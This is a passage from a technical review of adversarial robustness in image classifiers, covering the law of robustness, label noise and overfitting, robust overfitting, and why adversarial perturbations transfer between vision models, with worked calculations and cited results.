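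A network with 79 million parameters accordingly classified 71.6% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks, compared with 70.7% for an earlier network with 267 million parameters that had used the same amount of computation. The smaller network also saw more data, so the comparison isn't evidence that the extra parameters did harm. The best network in the study reached 73.7%.

The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however large the networks become. One reason is that some perturbations change what the picture shows. The best network misclassified 2,629 altered images. People on the research team and GPT-4 together judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong class as the network. So a shared mistake may simply mean that the altered picture looks like something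 else, at least when the attack is on a robust network.

### Why fitting noise smoothly takes many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a theoretical reason why capacity can help. Their theorem is about steepness, which they measure by the Lipschitz constant. This is the largest change in a function's output per unit of distance between any two inputs:

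$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

If the Lipschitz constant is 2, changing the output by 1 takes a perturbation of length at least 0.5. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $p$ the number of parameters. The labels contain some noise, which means that even the best possible prediction from the inputs would leave an average squared error of $s^2$. If a model's training error is below $s^2$ by some amount $\tau$, it has fitted part of the noise, and with high probability

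$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \text{constant} \times \frac{\tau}{s} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With few parameters, a model can fit the noise only by being steep somewhere.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not enormous, that small changes to them have a limited effect on the output, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Under isoperimetry, a function that is not steep has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. This is true, for example, of points spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions. The proof then works by counting:

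1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and assign random labels of +1 and −1 to the inputs. Since the function is almost constant, its chance of fitting a label far from its usual value is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. Its chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is at most $e^{p - nd/L^2}$.
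4. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which means that $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

For MNIST, $n$ is 60,000 and $d$ is 784, so $nd$ is about 47 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for several model sizes, omitting the constants and the factor $\tau/s$. Inputs have a length of about 1. The last column is the shortest distance over which a model with exactly that Lipschitz constant could change its output by 1, for example from a score of +1 to the boundary at 0.

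| Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 0.065 |
| 3 million | 4 | 0.25 |
| 47 million | 1 | 1 |

Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, where accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They think $d$ should be lower than 784, the number of pixels, because images of digits vary in far fewer ways. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the theorem suggests a smooth model needs 1 million to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they suggest 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They call this comparison highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the guess about dimension.

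The theorem also gives a lower limit on the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from any image an attacker would start with. More parameters don't guarantee a smooth model either, since training may not find one. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to $n$, rather than to $nd$, may be enough for data without isoperimetry. The original theorem uses squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends such results to the losses commonly used in classification.

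This contradicts the assumption that, among models that fit some of the noise, the ones with fewer parameters are safer. It is still consistent with the idea that overfitting causes vulnerability, because the theorem applies only to models that have fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would avoid the problem.

### Parameters, steepness and noise

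Bubeck and Sellke also describe a smooth model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones. It places a gently sloping bump around each training example, with a height equal to that example's label, and adds the bumps together. In high dimensions, random inputs are far enough apart that the bumps don't interfere. For each of the $n$ examples, the model stores $d$ coordinates and a label. That makes $n(d+1)$ numbers, or about 47 million for a dataset the size of MNIST. But the model is useless for classifying new data, because its output is zero almost everywhere away from the training examples.

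Comparing this model with some of the others shows that neither the number of parameters nor the fit to noise determines how easy a model is to fool:

| Model | Parameters | Fits noise? | Easy to fool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression on MNIST | 7,850 | Hardly | Yes |
| Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine, regularised | About 10,000 | Little | No |
| The same machine, unregularised | About 10,000 | Completely | Yes |
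| Random two-layer network | Few or many | No | Yes |
| Sum of bumps | $n(d+1)$ | Completely | Not near its training examples |

Softmax regression and the random network are easy to fool even though they fit little or no noise. The sum of bumps fits all the noise but is not easy to fool. Overfitting is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability, although the two support vector machines show that it can be a cause.

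### Regularised targets and simple sources

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that simpler models were harder to fool, which seems to contradict the evidence from adversarial training. They trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity version of each of several types of classifier to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. For most types, including neural networks, the two versions differed only in the strength of regularisation. Their accuracy on ordinary images was similar. When the attacker had full access to the model, the low-complexity version was less vulnerable for every type they could test this way.

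The low-complexity versions also had smaller gradients with respect to the input. For a small perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ made for a source model, the loss of the target model rises by about

$$\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell\| \cos\phi$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the target model's loss and $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. If an attacker has direct access to the target model, the angle is zero and only the steepness matters. For a transferred attack, the models' gradients also have to point in similar directions.

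Stronger regularisation didn't change the number of parameters in the neural networks, so these results don't conflict with Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks do better under adversarial training. The results are consistent with the overfitting hypothesis, but regularisation can reduce a model's steepness as well as its fit to noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Steepness is also hard to interpret, because halving all the weights of a linear classifier, including its constant, halves its gradient without moving the boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing gradient sizes or complexity between different types of model.

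Simpler source models also produced examples that transferred better. Demontis and colleagues argue that a complex model's loss changes a lot when the model is trained on a different sample of the same data, so an attack may find a peak that other models don't have. The linear calculation gives the same result. A perturbation made for a source model whose noise is half as long as the signal changes an independent target's score by $0.89\epsilon$, compared with the earlier figure of $0.32\epsilon$ for noise three times as long. Mądry and colleagues found that as network capacity increased, examples transferred less well and the gradients of source and target became less correlated.

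If adversarial examples transferred because of accidents of training, a source model with more of these accidents should not be worse at producing examples that transfer. Demontis and colleagues also trained their source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits, so the models can't have overfitted to the same images. But the experiment had only two classes, so it can't show whether the models would have chosen the same wrong class from several.

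## When does overfitting make a model easier to fool?

Overfitting can make a model much easier to fool when some training labels are wrong and the model fits them exactly. Each wrong label creates a small region of wrong answers, and if there are enough of them, most inputs have one within an attacker's reach. The model can still do well on new data because few ordinary inputs fall inside these regions. This is the best evidence for the overfitting hypothesis. But random label errors do more harm than the errors people actually make. In a test on CIFAR-10, human errors had little effect on robustness.

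### How wrong labels create weak spots

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example, so it fits every training label, right or wrong. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct class is always A. There are 1,000 evenly spaced training examples, and a random 1% of them are mislabelled B.

1. Around each B example, the rule returns B over an interval 0.001 wide.
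2. There are about ten such intervals, which cover 1% of the line, so the rule is right on 99% of new inputs.
3. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.05 either way has about 100 training examples within reach. The chance that all of them have the correct label is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.
4. The attacker can therefore fool the rule on about 63% of inputs.

With 10,000 examples and the same share of wrong labels, the rule is still right on 99% of new inputs, but the attacker can now fool it on more than 99.99% of them. More data makes this kind of vulnerability worse, whereas in the linear calculation earlier in the report, more data helped.

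The ordinary error of the nearest-neighbour rule stays at 1% here, however much data it has. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) studied rules that fit every label with less error, including one that interpolates linearly between training examples. If a triangle has a training example at each corner and one is mislabelled, interpolation gives the wrong class only where the mislabelled corner has more than half of the weight. This region is a half-size copy of the triangle. In $d$ dimensions, the corresponding shape has $d+1$ corners, and the half-size copy fills only $1/2^d$ of it, compared with about $1/d$ for the nearest-neighbour rule. In ten dimensions, these fractions are about 0.1% and 10%.

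Belkin and colleagues also proved that, as the training data grow, the wrong regions can shrink to a vanishing share of the data and still come arbitrarily close to every input. They assumed that every training label has some chance of being wrong, and that the model fits all the labels while approaching the best possible accuracy. For the proof, they covered the input space with a finite number of small balls. With enough data, every ball contains a wrong label, which the model fits, so every input has a wrong region nearby, however small the balls are. The pocket version of the overfitting hypothesis had lacked a way for training to create the pockets, and this result provides one.

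The difficulty is that the number of balls can be very large. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved a version of the result for any model that fits all its labels, and calculated how much data the result requires. For MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.2, they estimated $10^{784}$ images. They also proved that no general theorem can require much less data. If the data are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, some classifier can fit about $1.01^d$ noisy labels and still resist small perturbations. With $d = 3{,}072$, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, that would be about 19 trillion labels.

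So if wrong labels harm real networks, the harm must come from how networks classify the points around the mislabelled examples. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie on a line and a model that misclassifies points in T-shaped regions. The stem of each T touches the line only at a mislabelled example, so accuracy on ordinary data barely falls. The bar spreads out just above the line, so moving any data point beneath the bar slightly upwards leads to a wrong answer. They conjecture that networks behave similarly.

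### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, built a simple task from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was one of these images plus random noise, and they gave some the wrong label. When the noise was weak, examples of the same class were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it made few errors even under attack. With stronger noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted every label. At one noise level, across a range of wrong-label rates, its error on new images stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose considerably.

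In the network's internal representation, most of the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, which also fits the explanation. There were far fewer adversarial examples after 20 training steps, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160 steps, when it had also fitted the wrong ones.

On the full MNIST dataset, random labels again raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary error. When Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the images (about 9,000) random labels, ordinary training fitted them all. Adversarial training only partly reduced this memorisation. The adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of them random, so it still fitted most of the random labels.

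Real labelling errors seem to matter less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks to fit three sets of labels for CIFAR-10. One set was the original labels, one came from a majority vote among three people for each image and was wrong about 9% of the time, and one had random errors at the same rate. The random errors reduced robustness more than the human ones, and the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The original labels contain a few errors too, but if adding many more human errors made little difference, removing those few would probably not help much.

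Human labelling errors may do less harm than random ones because people tend to mislabel unusual images. A wrong label on an odd-looking cat affects how the model classifies images close to it, and an attacker has few of those to start from. Random errors also fall on typical cats, which have many similar images around them that an attacker could use.

Sanyal and colleagues concluded that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust. They trained networks on clusters of points with no wrong labels, and the networks drew simple boundaries that passed close to many of the points. The nearest-neighbour rule was much more robust on the same data, although wrong labels make it very easy to fool. They also trained a network on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then combined its outputs into broader classes. This network made fewer errors under attack than one trained directly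 on the broad classes. Both were trained on the same images, so the choice of classes alone can change how easy a network is to fool.

### Fitting noise with many weak features

Regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, can also fit noise without losing accuracy. Suppose a linear model learns from $n = 10{,}000$ examples whose target values contain noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. Each input has one useful feature and $p = 1{,}000{,}000$ irrelevant ones, each with variance $v = 0.000001$. The irrelevant part of an input has a length of about $\sqrt{pv} = 1$, and the irrelevant parts of different inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so the model can fit the noise in each example almost separately.

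- The weights it needs for this have a squared length of about $n\sigma^2/(pv) = 100$, so their length is 10.
- On a new input, they add an error with variance $100v = 0.0001$, which is typically about 0.01.
- An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 along these weights changes the prediction by 1, a hundred times the typical error.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that overfitting can make a model easier to fool even if the true function is robust. They studied "benign overfitting", which means fitting noisy data exactly while still predicting well. Under their conditions, the ordinary error falls to zero as the amount of data grows, while the error under attack grows without limit. Without noise in the data, fitting every example gives a robust model, so the noise causes the harm. They proved a similar result for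 very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training.

Hao and Zhang present this as evidence against the idea that extra parameters make such models robust. The evidence is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's bound, which implies that many parameters are necessary for a smooth fit to noisy data, but not that they are sufficient.

Regularisation helps in some of these cases. In the example above, a penalty on the squared weights could shrink the harmful weights about a hundredfold while reducing the weight on a useful feature with variance 1 by only about 1%. But Hao and Zhang also proved that if the features' variances and true weights decline slowly enough, no penalty gives both robustness and the accuracy of the unpenalised model. Roughly speaking, no clear gap then separates the features to keep from those to suppress.

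Fitting noise is not always harmful. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error under moderate perturbations.

### Boundary tilting and regularisation

The irrelevant features in the regression example are directions in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin described the same problem in classifiers as boundary tilting. If the data are normally distributed, tilting a boundary from angle $\theta_1$ to angle $\theta_2$ towards a low-variance direction changes the class of this share of the data:

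$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan(r\tan\theta_2) - \arctan(r\tan\theta_1)\Big]$$

Here $r^2$ is the variance along the low-variance direction divided by the variance along the direction the boundary tilts away from. In the earlier example, $r^2$ was one in a million, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed only 0.2% of the answers. The same tilt would change 2% of them if $r^2$ were one in ten thousand, and 17% if it were one in a hundred. A large tilt therefore goes unnoticed on ordinary data only if $r^2$ is tiny.

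Tanay and Griffin measured a boundary's tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closest. Some tilt usually improves accuracy, so not all tilting is overfitting. Tilting past the most accurate boundary only makes the model easier to fool. Very strong regularisation brings a support vector machine back towards the nearest-centroid classifier, while using no regularisation, as in their experiment with artificial images, lets it tilt too far.

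Suitable regularisation can therefore remove the useless tilt without reducing accuracy. Removing the rest of the tilt makes the classifier less accurate, and even the nearest-centroid classifier can have adversarial examples. For deep networks, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes tilt along low-variance directions.

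### Would two models share these weak spots?

Two models that fit the same mislabeled training image will make the same mistake on images close to it. If the training set contains a cat labeled "dog", both models classify that image as a dog. They will also classify another cat picture as a dog if an attacker alters it to be close enough to the mislabeled one.

However, the two models' wrong regions may differ in size. If the training examples form a shape with equal sides, the wrong region for linear interpolation lies inside the one for the nearest-neighbour rule, so every example that fools linear interpolation also fools the nearest-neighbour rule. But an example that only just fools the nearest-neighbour rule then does not fool linear interpolation. Shared wrong labels could therefore produce both imperfect transfer between models and strong agreement on the wrong class.

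Training the models on separate data would remove most of the overlap between their wrong regions. Suppose a second nearest-neighbour model on the number line learns from its own examples, 1% of which have wrong labels, in different places from the first model's. If an attacker moves inputs into the first model's wrong regions, the second model will be wrong only about 1% of the time. With more classes, the two models would still rarely both be wrong, though when they were, they might agree on the class, because people who label images tend to confuse the same classes. Memorised wrong labels therefore don't explain the transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

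An experiment could separate the effects of memorised labels from those of useful features by varying the training images and the quality of their labels. The training sets should be the same size, and the researchers should record which wrong class each model predicts.

| Training images | Labels | Agreement if memorised labels cause it | Agreement if useful features cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
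| Same for both models | Original | High | High |
| Same for both models | Cleaned | Lower | High |
| Separate | Original | Lower | High |
| Separate | Cleaned | Lower | High |

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Szegedy and colleagues used separate images, but they did not clean the labels or report which wrong digits the networks gave. Demontis and colleagues also used separate images, but with only two classes. Paleka and Sanyal varied the labels, but they measured each network's errors separately and did not measure whether the networks agreed.

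A more direct test would be to train two models on the same images with different wrong labels, so that one learns to call a particular cat a dog and the other a frog. If memorised labels determine the wrong class, the first model should mistake adversarial examples near that cat for dogs, and the second should mistake them for frogs.

### Robustness can require more data

A model can also be vulnerable because it has too little training data to show which small patterns are real. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes whose averages are opposite patterns of values, with normally distributed noise around them. For example, each input might have 10,000 values, each with an average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use one training example as its weights, with the signs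 reversed if the example comes from the second class.

For a new input, the score averages 10,000 on the correct side with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is right well over 99% of the time. But an attacker who changes every value by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000, which nearly always fools the classifier. If the weights are the average of ten examples, much of the noise cancels. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500, and the classifier is still right more than 99% of the time even under attack.

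Schmidt and colleagues showed that one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy in this model, while robustness to a perturbation of $\epsilon$ per value needs $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The lack of robustness comes from too little information in the training data rather than excess capacity. The requirement holds for every learning algorithm, so a simpler model or a better penalty cannot remove the need for data.

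The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. When every value is exactly +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 does not. The pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, which may be why robustness is easier to achieve there than on CIFAR-10.

Scarce data could explain why models are vulnerable without explaining why attacks transfer between models trained on separate data. In the example with 10,000 values, an attack on a classifier trained on one example would lower the score of a classifier trained on a different example by only about 800 out of 10,000. Attacks do transfer between models that share their few training examples in the proof by Schmidt and colleagues, which uses the same perturbation for each class, whatever the model.

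Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a perturbation changes the model's answer. Measuring instability requires no labels. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple settings, more data widens the gap between the errors of adversarially trained and ordinary models on unaltered inputs.

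### Adversarial training can overfit

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust if training continues for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, the size of each parameter update. It then rose for the rest of training, even though the error on attacked training images kept falling. The table gives the lowest error during training and the error at the end. (SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.)

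| Dataset | Largest change per pixel (0–255) | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. On CIFAR-10, this made standard adversarial training about as good as TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on the weights, larger networks, and training images that were partly hidden or blended together, but none of these worked better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled data sometimes worked better, but only if they stopped training at the right moment.

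Later work suggests that robust overfitting can be avoided. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found no robust overfitting when the training attacks were weak, and proposed a training method to prevent it when they are strong. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if the classes are well separated, there are large networks that fit their adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data. The proof does not show that ordinary training will find these networks.

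Robust overfitting arises in networks that train on adversarial examples, so it does not explain why ordinary networks have them. It also does not explain most of the errors that adversarially trained networks make. On CIFAR-10, stopping training at the best moment reduced the error under attack by 8.2 percentage points, but the network still misclassified 43.2% of the attacked images.

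## Can linearity and similar decision boundaries explain the agreement?

Linearity and similar boundaries explain much of why the same example fools several models, but less of why the models choose the same wrong class. Different models often learn boundaries that lie close together, so a perturbation that carries an image well past one boundary usually carries it past the others. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. That explanation works fairly well for MNIST but less well for ImageNet.

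### Small changes that add up

If an attacker may change each of $d$ pixels by at most $\epsilon$, pixel $i$ can change a linear classifier's score by at most $\epsilon |w_i|$. The attacker achieves this at every pixel at once by setting $\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which changes the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \epsilon \, m \, d$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. With $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 3.9 for the 784 pixels of MNIST and about 750 for a colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values. Random signs would mostly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, random signs typically change the score by only about 0.14 for MNIST and 1.9 for the photograph.

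High dimension alone doesn't make a linear classifier easy to fool, because the scores of ordinary images can grow with $d$ too. If every pixel is black in one class and white in the other, an attacker has to change each pixel by 0.5 to reach the boundary, however many pixels there are. This is why the regularised classifier that Tanay and Griffin trained on half-black and half-white images was hard to fool.

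The problem arises when the classes differ only slightly at each pixel. Suppose that each of 784 pixels averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. For the first class, the sum of the pixels averages 7.84 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who lowers every pixel by 0.02 moves the average to −7.84, and the classifier is then wrong 99.7% of the time. With many pixels, a model can be accurate by adding up differences too faint for people to notice, and an attacker can reverse them. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography".

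They argued that deep networks behave in much the same way, because designers choose units such as ReLUs, whose linearity over much of their range makes them easy to train. In one example, they increased the perturbation of an image of a 4, and the network's scores for the ten digits changed in a nearly piecewise linear way.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the assumption more directly by calculating exactly which of a ReLU network's linear pieces lie on the straight line from an image to its one-step adversarial example. In networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along the line, although one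 would expect them to have more if too much linearity made networks vulnerable.

This rules out the idea that the networks are literally linear around each image. It is weaker evidence against a looser version of that idea, because a few images can dominate an average of relative errors, and an attack only needs a net rise in the loss over the whole distance.

### The reference classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models choose the same wrong class because neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. This linear classifier has similar weights when trained on different parts of that set, because the weights reflect patterns that hold for new data. In the earlier linear calculation, the shared signal $\mu$ would then be much longer than each model's own noise. With several classes, each class would have a stable weight vector, so an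 attack would lead different models to the same wrong class.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the high agreement between their maxout network and softmax regression, a linear classifier, as evidence that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer. They conceded that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the maxout network's mistakes or all the mistakes that models share.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much agreement resemblance to a linear classifier leaves unexplained. Softmax regression agreed with the maxout network on 84.6% of shared errors and with the RBF network on 53.6%. If the maxout and RBF networks had nothing in common except their resemblance to softmax regression, they would agree on about $0.846 \times 0.536 \approx 45\%$ of shared errors, plus about 1% by chance. They agreed on 54.3%. The three figures cover different sets of examples, so the gap is only weak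 evidence that the two networks share something the linear classifier lacks.

The weights may also vary more across training sets than the hypothesis allows. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred far less often between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST than between networks trained on the same half. A linear classifier is also a more plausible stand-in for a network on MNIST, where it gets most digits right, than on ImageNet, where a linear function of the pixels would do badly.

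### How many directions fool both models?

If a network is roughly linear, a perturbation only needs a large enough component along the gradient, and many directions have one. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many such directions there are at right angles to one another.

Suppose that the loss must rise by $\gamma$ before the model changes its answer. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient $g$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|$, so a direction is good enough if it achieves at least the fraction

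$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon \|g\|}$$

of that rise. The largest possible number of good directions at right angles to one another is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, or $d$ if that is smaller. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared components of $g$ along perpendicular directions add up to at most $\|g\|^2$, and each good direction uses up at least $\alpha^2\|g\|^2$. If the attack along the gradient is five times as strong as necessary, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are 25 good directions.

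Tramèr and colleagues constructed these directions for MNIST images, using perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5, and tested them on a second network. They also tried random perturbations from the space spanned by the successful directions.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fooled the source model | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Directions that also fooled the target model | 24.9 | 2.2 |
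| Random perturbations from this space that fooled the source model | 99% | 80% |
| Random perturbations from this space that fooled the target model | 89% | 63% |

These per-image averages show that shared errors occupy broad regions, which is evidence against the pocket version of the overfitting hypothesis. The usually cited figure of about 25 shared adversarial dimensions applies only to the fully connected pair, and it depends on the perturbation limit. Doubling $\epsilon$ halves $\alpha$ and allows four times as many directions on the source model. A length of 5 is already large, at about 0.18 per pixel.

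### The distance between boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before each model's prediction changes. They moved images in three kinds of direction: towards the nearest test image of another class, along an adversarial perturbation, and towards a random input that the model assigned to another class. They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, and repeated the test on DREBIN, a collection of harmless and malicious Android apps.

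For most pairs of models, the gap between the two decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the nearer boundary. This held even in random directions, so the similarity isn't limited to directions that attackers use. The main exception was in the directions of adversarial perturbations made for the support vector machine, where the gaps were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was due to how they had combined the machine's separate classifiers for each digit.

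In one comparison of two neural networks, the source model's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore fool both networks in a typical case. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still well within the attack's length of 5. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that enlarged perturbations transferred much better than the smallest ones.

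### A perturbation made without a model

If models share a direction because it is in the data, an attacker should be able to find it without any model. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with the 3s and 7s in MNIST. They moved each digit a distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, away from its own class. The altered digits were still easy to read, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

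| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

This is some of the best evidence for the linear account, because the perturbation can't depend on the quirks of any particular model. It was least effective on the convolutional network, which is the closest of the four to the networks people use for photographs.

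Tramèr and colleagues derived a condition under which such a perturbation must fool some inputs. They treat each model as a linear classifier with weights $w$ that acts on features $\phi(x)$, such as the outputs of a network's second-to-last layer. The condition has two parts:

- The weights must lean towards the difference between the two classes' average features. The cosine of the angle between them, $\Delta$, must be well above the model's error rate.
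- Moving an image along the difference in average pixels must move its features mostly along the difference in average features, with little sideways movement.

They report that the linear, quadratic and fully connected models met the second part of the condition and the convolutional network did not. However, the published condition multiplies the sideways movement by $(1-\Delta)/\Delta$. The worst-case factor is actually $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}/\Delta$, because a unit vector with cosine $\Delta$ to one direction can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$ to a perpendicular one. For the quadratic model, with $\Delta = 0.51$, the correction raises the factor from about 1.0 to about 1.7. The corrected condition is stricter, so fewer models may meet it. The measured drops in accuracy don't depend on the condition.

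They also built a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between two accurate, vulnerable models. On ordinary 3s and 7s, examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so that the product of the two pixels identifies the class perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't, because neither pixel alone predicts the class.

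After training on the altered images, the linear model was still vulnerable to ordinary attacks, and an attack on the two central pixels fooled the quadratic model, but neither kind of attack transferred to the other model. The task is artificial, but it shows that two models can be accurate and easy to fool without being vulnerable to the same perturbations. For attacks to transfer, the models also have to rely on some of the same patterns.

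### Must accurate classifiers share perturbations?

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, any two accurate classifiers share small perturbations. The classifiers don't have to be linear. The theorem assumes that:

- A generator $g$ produces every image from a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, $z$.
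- The generator is smooth. In the simplest case, moving $z$ by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$.
- The two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\beta$ of the images, as they must if both are accurate.
- No class is too common. The share of images in any class, plus $\beta$, is at most one half.

Then the share of images for which a single perturbation of length at most $\eta$ changes both classifiers' answers is at least

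$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \, e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2\beta$$

With $L = 1$, $\eta = 3$ and $\beta = 0.02$, this is about 95%. If the images are scaled to be about as long as $z$, their typical length is $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation is 3% of an image's length when $d$ is 10,000 but 30% when $d$ is 100.

The proof relies on a property of the normal distribution. If a region contains at least half of the probability, more than 99.8% of points lie within a distance of 3 of it. Images that neither classifier calls a cat make up at least half of the probability, so almost every cat image is close to one of them.

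The generator could have produced that nearby image, so it may really show a dog. The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, and to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision resists small perturbations, smooth generators with many dimensions can't be a correct model of natural images. The theorem also proves only that a shared perturbation exists, so an attack on one model may find a different perturbation that the other model resists.

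### Nearly perpendicular gradients

The linear account is weakest on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of their five networks on the same photographs. The angles between the gradients were about 88 to 89 degrees, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. The cosines would be close to 1 if the networks had all learned roughly the same linear function. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports a similar average cosine of 0.024 between the networks used in a standard attack and networks the attack did not use. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) also describes the alignment between ordinary models as negligible.

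Yet the networks' decision boundaries looked very similar. Liu and colleagues mapped the class each network gave at every point on a plane through a photograph, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The region each network classified correctly had a similar outline for all five.

Linear networks could not produce both results. If two linear models gave the photograph the same score, and their gradients had equal length and a cosine of 0.02 between them, the second model's boundary would be 50 times as far from the photograph as the first's, measured along the first model's gradient. The networks' functions must therefore be nonlinear over this distance.

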